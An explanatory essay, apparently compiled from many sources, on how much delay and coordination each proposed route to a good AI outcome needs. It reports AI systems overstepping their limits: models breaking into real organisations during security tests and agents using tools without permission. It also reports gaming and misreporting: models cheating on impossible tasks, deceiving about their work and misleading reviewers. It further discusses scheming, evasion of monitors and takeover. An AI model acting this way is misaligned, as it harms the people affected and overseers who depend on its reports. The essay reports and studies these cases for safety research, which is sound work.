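# How much time and global coordination each proposed route to a good AI outcome requires

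## What a route is, and how its need for time and coordination is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, including AI research. Definitions differ a little. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the word only for AI that is *much* better than the best humans. Nobody had built superintelligence by late 2026, though the leading AI companies were moving towards it. People who want its arrival to go well disagree about what that would take, particularly how many years of work it needs and how many companies and governments would have to agree to allow that time.

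Most of their worry concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. *2.4 Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, adds that the match has to last as systems become more capable. This is difficult because developers have to infer how a system will behave when they can no longer correct it from watching how it behaves while they still can.

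Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would at some stage take control. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a more specific argument in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. But a clever AI system that understands its own situation and has ended up with the wrong aims might work out that its developers would change those aims if they knew. It would then hide them until it no longer needed to. A trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both pass a test, so the usual process would miss the errors that matter most. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. He also fears that a few people could use superintelligence to seize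 power. Alignment alone would not prevent this, because an AI that does what its owner intends would also serve a would-be dictator.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented. The survey is good evidence that worry about such outcomes extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is anywhere near 10%.

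A route is a proposed way for humanity to get from today's AI to a good long-term outcome. People back at least six:

- Relying on luck: companies build superintelligence as fast as they can, and things turn out well without any special effort.
- Aligning AI by experiment: developers audit a system during training, rewind the training when they find signs of misalignment, and try again, as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes.
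- Slowing development under a treaty: the United States and China agree to hold AI progress to a limited speed for about a decade and use the time to make it safe.
- Solving alignment or ethics by theory: researchers work out how to specify a trustworthy mind, or what humanity ought to want from one, before anybody builds superintelligence.
- Enhancing humans: parents use reprogenetics, technology that lets them choose or alter the genes of their future children, to raise abler people who then take on the problem.
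- Emulating brains: scientists make computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to reproduce their workings, so that the first minds to surpass ours start out as human ones.

The routes overlap. A treaty could buy time for experiment or for theory, and enhanced humans might be the ones who finish the theory.

### Required delay

Every route takes some number of years. Whether that is a problem depends on the default date, the year in which superintelligence would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development. The difference is the required delay:

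required delay = finishing year − default date

A route that needs 30 years of work starting in 2026 ends in 2056. It requires 26 years of delay if the default date is 2030, and 6 years if the default date is 2050. A route that would finish by the default date requires no delay.

A route's finishing year is its starting year plus the years of work, so each year that passes before anyone starts adds a year to the required delay. Each year by which superintelligence is closer than people had thought also adds a year. A route's backers can reduce the delay by shortening the work with more money, more people or AI labour (research that AI systems do in place of humans). But they can't make the work shorter than its serial time, the part that no added resource removes, such as the years a child takes to grow up.

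The finishing year in the formula has to be the year in which the route would finish *with the slowdown in force*. Researchers who align AI by experiment learn from the newest systems, so some of their work would stop if development of those systems stopped, while a geneticist's work would carry on much as before.

It also matters whether developers stop or merely go slower. Under a halt, in which frontier development stops, each year that passes is a year of delay. A slowdown, in which it continues at a deliberately limited speed, yields less. Suppose that *n* years of work at full speed remain before superintelligence, and that developers proceed at a fraction *f* of that speed. The remaining work then takes *n/f* years, and the delay is *n/f* − *n*. With four years left, going at half speed buys four years. With one year left it buys one, and a route that requires 26 years of delay would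 need developers to creep along at a twenty-seventh of full speed. (A pause is just a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary.)

### The default date

Forecasts of the default date moved sharply in November 2026, mainly because of one investigation. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of systems helps the next arrive sooner, so a forecast that assumes a steady pace gives too late a date. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found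 most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The resulting dates vary widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone closest to superintelligence as defined above, arrives before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so these are forecasts of the default date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence is less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi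 Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. The latest dates come from the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents, Portfolio reports, gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap.

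These numbers do not all deserve the same weight. The survey answers date from 2024, before the speed-up that METR measured, and "every task" is a wider target than mental tasks alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This favours the earlier dates, although 18 months is a short period for judging forecasters.

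The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its own dates, though. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's findings then pointed to a large AI-driven speed-up. Lifland and colleagues write that in August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

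The group reached its new dates by several methods. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 after being adjusted to match the speed-up the group infers from METR's findings. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods draw on data from the same company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace proves temporary, the dates from those methods will all be wrong.

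Mowshowitz concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. The delay a route requires should therefore be worked out for several default dates, as the table does for three lengths of work, all starting in 2026.

| Work needed | Finishing year | Default date 2027 | Default date 2030 | Default date 2042 | Default date 2050 |
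|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2027 | none | none | none | none |
| 10 years | 2036 | 9 years | 6 years | none | none |
| 30 years | 2056 | 29 years | 26 years | 14 years | 6 years |

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2042 can back a ten-year programme without asking any government to slow AI development, but someone who expects it in 2027 can't, even if they agree on everything else about the programme.

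### Who has to agree

The second measure is the coordination level, meaning who must agree for a route to work. There are five levels: nobody, one company, one government, the US and China, or nearly all states.

The delay a route requires largely determines the level of coordination it needs, because a developer or country can delay alone only within its lead time. Lead time is how long it can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Suppose the leading company would build superintelligence at the default date and its nearest rival nine months later. The leader can then stop for up to nine months on its own and still arrive first. If a route needs a longer delay, somebody has to restrain the rival as well. A government can do this when both companies are on its soil, and the limit then becomes that country's lead over the next one, which for the United States is China. An agreement between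 those two lasts only until a third country could catch up, so a delay of decades would need nearly all countries to take part.

Lifland and colleagues warn that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the finished model, so a lead of many months could vanish in a day. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. Both claims can be true, because a country that copies the leader can stay close behind while the leader races, but has less to copy when the leader slows down. If both are right, a single government could gain more delay by slowing down than its measured lead suggests.

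A route can also need agreement without any delay. Aligning AI by experiment may be finished before the default date, but some company still has to commit staff and computing power to the audits and act on bad results.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined time and coordination in a single scale. He ordered strategies by political will, from most to least, and included a fifth, Plan E, for the case in which hardly anyone tries.

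| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
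| D | A small team inside an unwilling company | Very little | Getting useful research out of AI systems on limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none | Trying to raise political will |

The handoff in Plans C and D is the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. A few months might be enough for these plans because the humans try to make only one generation of AI trustworthy enough to carry on the work, rather than solve alignment for superintelligence themselves.

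Greenblatt estimated each plan's takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems end up in control instead of humans. His estimates range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, and they are one researcher's judgements. The 68-point difference cannot be attributed to time alone, because Plan A has about ten more years of lead time than Plan E but also more people working on the problem, more resources for them and leaders who are more willing to listen.

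Each plan on this scale describes how much time and agreement is available, and comparing that with what a route needs gives a rough test of whether the plan is sufficient. If the default date is 2030, the 30-year route requires 26 years of delay, 16 more than even Plan A provides. If the default date is 2050, the same route requires 6 years, which Plan A provides but Plan B does not. Kokotajlo's group also used the name "Plan A" for the US–China deal in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. That deal belongs at the top of Greenblatt's scale, while the scenario's Plan S, a full shutdown of frontier development, lies beyond it.

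Greenblatt drew up the scale a year before METR reported on Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. A faster pace may shorten the lead times. If a rival also progresses twice as fast as before, it closes a nine-month gap in four and a half months, leaving correspondingly less time for Plan C. METR examined only Anthropic, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's rivals have sped up.

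Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, where he thinks company staff and leaders can make the most difference. He puts the risk of AI takeover under Plan E at 75%, which leaves a one in four chance that AI systems do not take control even when almost nobody has tried to prevent it.

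## Relying on luck

People who rely on luck are betting on something like that one chance in four, though most of them would put the odds higher. They think alignment may turn out to be so easy that the training that companies already do for commercial reasons will make systems safe as well as capable. This route therefore requires no delay, whatever the default date, and no agreement from any company or government.

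Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the first full case for this in his essay *Success without dignity* (2023). He imagined a future in which humanity handles the risk of AI takeover badly, the field working on it stays about as small and uninfluential as it was, and nobody has a surprising insight. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10%. He argued that takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof lies with people who are sure it will happen. One reader answered that the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media, have rarely foreseen the consequences well, so trouble is just as natural a starting assumption. Neither assumption settles much, and the case depends on some more specific claims about how AI systems learn.

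### The argument, premise by premise

*Models trained on human text acquire human concepts.* A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Karnofsky suggested that it may learn from this what it means to do what a supervisor hopes it will do, as most people would understand that. Later training would then only have to steer the model towards that idea, which might take little effort. But the same writing also contains the idea of fooling a supervisor and plenty of human ambition. If the premise holds, alignment is easier, but it's still uncertain which of these ideas the model will act on.

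*Training rewards helpful conduct.* After the reading stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and they reward good results. If the rewards are accurate and even simple audits make cheating hard, honest help may be the easiest thing for the model to learn. Companies have commercial reasons to want accurate rewards. Karnofsky worried most about rewarding a model for the outcome of a long task when nobody watches the steps, because the model can earn that reward by deception. He thought the models of 2023 looked fairly safe in this respect because they had gone through very little reinforcement learning, but he guessed that the situation would get worse.

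*Faults show up while systems are still weak.* A system too weak to hide a bad aim or do much damage will reveal its faults in time for developers to correct them. Kokotajlo's argument about deceptive systems applies here, and Karnofsky had already raised similar doubts himself. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. Even if the adult isn't pretending, the child has only seen them without power over it, and can't learn from that how they would behave with power.

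*Each generation helps to correct the next.* Developers would need trustworthy systems of roughly human ability, but would not have to align superintelligence directly. They could then run many copies of these systems to look for faults in their successors, do safety research and patch security holes a hostile AI might use. Karnofsky proposed AI "watchdogs", trained to make the best case that another AI is dangerous. This could fail if the watchdogs side with the systems they watch, or if their arguments become too hard for humans to judge. The whole approach could also fail if capabilities jump so quickly that no trustworthy generation comes in between.

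Karnofsky considered three main objections to the whole picture: AI may outgrow its supervisors too fast, human-level ability may come with ambitious, misaligned aims, and a few hostile systems may cause a catastrophe even if friendly ones far outnumber them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. Even so, if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. That is consistent with his claim of "more than 10%", but too low to justify confidence.

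### Later defenders

Two years later, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga went further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He wrote that he was fairly, though not fully, convinced that AI systems were already coming to do what their developers intend. Developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, as Karnofsky had guessed, but in Garriga's experience the models "just get better at following developer intent". He argued that they have a "basin of alignment", meaning that modest training pushes them towards good behaviour and they tend to stay there.

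Garriga cites an experiment in which a simulated trading agent, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information. He thinks the agent reasonably guessed that the managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The agent almost never made such trades when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged them. A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, cheated 35% of the time when Anthropic tested it on programming tasks that were impossible to do properly. Its instructions had told it to report such tasks and not to fake a result. Impossible tasks are a harsh test, but a manager's unspoken wish doesn't explain the cheating. Other commenters argued over whether quotations made up by chatbots are lies or honest errors.

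Defenders also disagree about what would make alignment easy. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, an essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written work, still makes a useful distinction. Some people think intelligence itself brings good aims, a view the essay attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Others, apparently including the policy writer Dean Ball and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expect commercial incentives to be enough. A more cautious version also relies on ordinary concern among company staff and ordinary regulation. None of these versions needs a slowdown, but the cautious one needs governments to act, so its coordination level is a little above "nobody".

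### Kind facts and kind events

Luck can mean that alignment was always easy. It can also mean that events help, either because an alarming but survivable failure comes early or because progress stalls for technical or economic reasons.

If alignment turns out to be easy, nobody needs extra time, because there is no long programme of work to finish. But it has to be easy for every developer. If it is easy only for a careful company, a careless rival can still build something dangerous, and the route then depends on Karnofsky's hope that well-behaved systems will keep the others in check. Easy alignment also would not stop a would-be dictator, and Garriga lists preventing a permanent "God-Emperor" among the problems that remain.

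A stall in AI progress would postpone the default arrival date of superintelligence without anyone having to agree to it. If superintelligence would have arrived in 2027 and a stall postpones it to 2033, a programme that ends in 2036 requires three years of deliberate delay instead of nine. An early warning delays nothing until people act on it. They still have to agree to slow down and then keep to the agreement, so anyone who counts on a warning is relying on one of the other routes and hoping the warning will create the political will for it.

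By the autumn of 2026, AI progress had not stalled, and METR had found that development at Anthropic was speeding up. There had also been warnings, in the form of a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These incidents had contributed to some temporary pauses and to calls from company leaders for a slower pace.

### How aligned current systems are

Developers rate the misalignment risk of their own models in system cards, the testing reports released with new models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's "very low" alignment risk rating for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents had made the company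 less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

A rating of "low" refers to the chance of catastrophic harm, which depends on much more than a model's aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but also that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. The last two reasons would not apply to a superintelligence, which could presumably act covertly very well. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* found that the reassurance in that earlier card sometimes went beyond its evidence, but stressed that this did not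 show the model to be unsafe.

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was also much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had widened its tests to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing still has limits. These scores are Anthropic's own, and although METR (2026) examined the model before its release, it assessed only the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment.

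The incidents are harder to interpret than either side might like. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. A model that breaks into what it believes is a practice target has not clearly disobeyed anyone. That excuse looks weaker for a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

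Neither set of incidents shows how often models misbehave in ordinary use. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, but many of those sessions would have offered no opportunity for a break-in. The institute's 43 runs were hacking exercises with Anthropic's usual security safeguards turned off, so they offered far more opportunity than a customer's session would.

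During a security exercise in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI agents also broke into Australia's public health insurer, a software packaging service and a German coding forum. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted images supplied by users to photo-sharing sites.

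In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services without asking. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work honestly. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent keep working when it meets obstacles and also stay within its permitted limits.

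This is a problem for the premise that training rewards helpful conduct. Customers want finished work, and a reward for finishing may also teach a model to ignore limits that get in the way. Digital Trends reports that the Hugging Face agents broke out while trying to complete their assignment. The incidents are only weak evidence that AI systems would try to take over, because an overeager agent is not the hidden enemy that Kokotajlo fears. They are much better evidence that commercial training does not yet reliably produce agents that stay within their authority. According to Engadget, OpenAI itself has written that the industry has not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

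Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra came to light within a week of each other and give conflicting evidence about how alignment changes with capability. Evidently it doesn't improve automatically, but it doesn't have to get worse either. The Astra decision also weakens one of Garriga's arguments. He noted that cheating seemed to decline with every release, but companies choose what to release. A model that gets worse may never reach the public, so training looks smoother than it is to anyone who judges by released models.

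People who believe in commercial incentives can fairly count the decision as a success, since OpenAI held back a valuable product when no law required it to. But a company that holds back a release can still use the model internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as less likely than harm from use inside the company.

### Whether cheap measures can raise the odds

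Karnofsky answered the objection that luck is not a plan by arguing that many successful human ventures look messy up close, and that a mosquito net full of holes still protects people. Humanity might be doomed or fine no matter how well people act, but in the cases between, he argued, every modest improvement in research, monitoring or security helps.

Low-effort measures change little if alignment is either trivial or nearly impossible. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is trivial, a 25% chance that it is hopeless and a 50% chance that it lies in between, where low-effort measures raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%. These measures then raise the overall chance of success from 45% to 55%. With chances of 5%, 75% and 20% instead, they raise it only from 13% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Karnofsky's reply holds under quite different views of the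 problem, and that someone who thinks alignment is very hard will want much more than low-effort measures.

The record of 2026 partly supports him. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged, an early example of AI systems checking other AI systems at a scale no human team could match. But the company didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. A seven-month delay is tolerable when a weak system breaks into a few outside systems, but it would not be if the system could take over.

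Speed also matters because the success of low-effort measures depends partly on time, which this route does nothing to provide. Karnofsky wrote in his Cold Takes essay that his hopes for alignment look much better if AI projects move cautiously than if they race. He also gave only even odds that researchers would learn to detect deception inside an AI's workings if they had less than a decade. As with aligning AI by experiment, a company also has to carry out the measures, so the coordination level rises from nobody to one company.

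## Aligning AI by experiment, with months to spare

Most AI companies work on alignment by training a model, testing it, looking for the cause of any fault they find, correcting it and training again. They then use the improved model to help with the next round of safety research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one cycle of this process. During limited use inside the company, a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and the model's alignment, and then restored limited access.

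This route doesn't need a theory of alignment. As models improve, they become more realistic subjects for experiments and more capable research assistants. Most of the work happens alongside ordinary development, and the part that has to wait for very capable AI takes months. The route therefore requires about the same delay whether superintelligence is expected in 2027 or 2042, although the earlier date leaves far less time to prepare.

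In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggested a plan for a company that expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the abilities of human experts) by 2027. He assumed that the company would follow his advice but would not accept a delay of more than three months. At a minimum, he thought, it had to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not scheming (successfully hiding aims of its own). An AI that met this condition might do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and the company could use the results to make the next system trustworthy. Hobbhahn considered his suggestions nowhere near sufficient and wanted AI companies to publish better ones.

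### The bumpers proposal

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is an attempt to meet Hobbhahn's second condition without a deep understanding of alignment. It is named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings, reading its written reasoning and trying to provoke it into behaving badly. If they see a warning sign, they look for its likely cause, such as a badly designed reward or poorly labelled data, then rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They continue monitoring the model after release and can retrain it if they find problems. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change their plan and explain as best they can why alignment looks intractable.

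The proposal is a bet that the loop will end after fairly few attempts and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic does not consider any single test reliable, but it expects that a model of about human ability could not evade half a dozen good ones at once.

Whether the second bet pays off depends partly on how often training produces an aligned model in the first place. Suppose that a fraction *a* of attempts do, that every aligned model passes the audits, and that a misaligned model passes with probability *m*. The chance that a model that has passed is misaligned is then

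(1 − *a*)*m* / [(1 − *a*)*m* + *a*]

If half of all attempts produce an aligned model and the audits miss one misaligned model in ten, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in ten produces an aligned model, that chance rises to 47%. Six independent tests that each missed half of the misaligned models would together miss one in 64. Using them instead would lower the 47% to 12%, though tests with a common blind spot would help much less.

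Each time developers repeat the loop, adjusting the training until a warning sign goes away, they select a little for models that evade the tests. Anthropic thinks that excellent versions of all its proposed tests might hold up over thousands of rounds. A developer with only two or three tests and some bad luck could be fooled after a handful of rounds.

The company also wrote that it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is encouraging, but its records would not include a fault that every test missed. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the case for several layers, because the tests before use missed failures that people noticed once the model was in use.

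Anthropic intends the method only for early AGI. It expects both bets to start failing with systems that reason much better than humans, because existing training methods may no longer align such systems and they may get round the tests in ways no human had thought of. It argues that by then developers should have trustworthy, human-level AI researchers to help them. The proposal therefore depends on how well AI can do alignment research.

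### AI systems as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten well-studied faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each fault, the experimenters chose a small open model and gave five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to work on the fault. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. It then shared its results with the other four agents and tried again. The experimenters barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark data, and rejected any method that significantly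 reduced the small model's general ability.

They scored each method by how much of the remaining gap it closed on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not do well by training the model for a single benchmark. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, while one that closed 90% on the first and none on the second would score zero.

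For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases to simulated conversations designed to bring out the fault. The faults became less common but did not disappear. On sycophancy, for example, the full team of agents closed only about a quarter of the gap in the runs Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their set-up mattered.

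For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. The comparison favoured the agents, however, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea made no clear difference.

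In the trial closest to what this route needs, one model worked on aligning a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With Sonnet 5's best dataset, only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was working towards that audit, so the score may overstate how well it did, and it doesn't measure other faults.

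Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that the experimenters reported for the faults came from the cheating attempts. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and a system that did might manipulate the scores unnoticed.

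This is good evidence that AI can already reduce faults that somebody has described and can measure. New or rare faults have no benchmark for an agent to work on. Chen and colleagues also cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers are more dangerous on questions where human judgement is poor, because people don't notice the researchers' mistakes. Even measurable faults may take much longer to fix if they appear only after an agent has worked for days. Capability research usually gets faster feedback, so it could advance faster than alignment research even while AI speeds up both.

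### A roadmap for a leading company

Greenblatt and a co-author wrote an alignment roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, to accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They wrote it for Plan C, in which a responsible company is in the lead and gets little help from governments. They assume the company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, a wider range than the 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's 2025 scale. The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases.

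The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI speeds up AI research labour about threefold. Until then, systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. It is hard to tell how much of this phase remained by late 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this figure measures overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Doubling the pace of overall progress may require speeding up labour considerably more than twofold, so Anthropic may already have been near the threshold.

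In the mitigation phase, AI is capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger, but also capable enough to do a lot of useful safety research. The company tries to rule out scheming while getting as much of that research done as it can. Since a schemer could pass ordinary tests, researchers can try to catch and study real schemers, train a model to act like one, or look for harmless behaviour with a similar structure. In one experiment of the last kind, a model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident of talking to a conservative, much as a schemer might misbehave only when confident that nobody is testing it. A remedy that works on a trained imitation or a harmless analogue might still fail on a real schemer, and the roadmap relies heavily on the hope that it will work on both.

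If researchers can rule out scheming, Greenblatt expects the rest of the alignment work to be closer to ordinary machine learning. The company builds accurate tests of behaviour, trains against some of them and keeps others back to check whether the good behaviour carries over to them. Accuracy matters because a model trained on a flawed test may learn to pass it without doing the task properly.

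The pause begins once AI is capable enough to automate both AI research and continuing safety work, even if it is not yet trustworthy. The company then stops raising general capability and uses most of its lead to make its existing systems trustworthy and better at safety work.

Pausing this late gets more research out of each month. Suppose the company can pause for six months. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, the pause yields 18 months of work at the old pace, and if ten times as fast, five years. Researchers can also study the systems they are about to trust, rather than the weaker predecessors they would have had in an earlier pause. This reasoning assumes that the company can reach this level without disaster. Even where that is doubtful, Greenblatt and his co-author would usually accept some extra danger in reaching this level in exchange for more time there.

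They make exceptions. A company with a very large lead has enough time to pause earlier as well. Slowing early may also have little downside if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

The last step is to hand the work over to AI systems, including the strategic decisions. These systems have to be good enough that each generation makes the next more aligned, wiser and more competent, but they don't have to be perfectly aligned. Greenblatt and his co-author recommend a deliberate handoff at the capability level where the company paused, since AI that can do all the relevant work will do it much faster than humans can. They expect companies to do worse in practice, by raising capability too quickly and losing track of what their systems are doing without ever deciding to hand over.

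OpenAI has publicly set a stricter condition for such a step. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". A pause of a few months would leave very little time for such choices.

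The company also has to keep some of its lead for after the handoff, because its AI systems will need time to check each successor and a careless rival won't take that time. If the leader then progresses at a fraction *v* of its rival's speed, a remaining lead of *L* months, measured at the rival's speed, will last *L*/(1 − *v*) months. At four-fifths of the rival's speed, three months of lead last 15 months and one month lasts five. In that time, the leader's systems might find an alignment method that slows development so little that rivals adopt it willingly, or the company might persuade governments to require one that slows it more. If the pause has used up the lead, the rival overtakes straight away.

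Greenblatt and his co-author write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows the roadmap. They present the plan as the best use of a few months and very limited political support. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, an earlier Redwood Research playbook for an imaginary responsible developer, comes with a similar warning: "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world".

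### Safety cases before training

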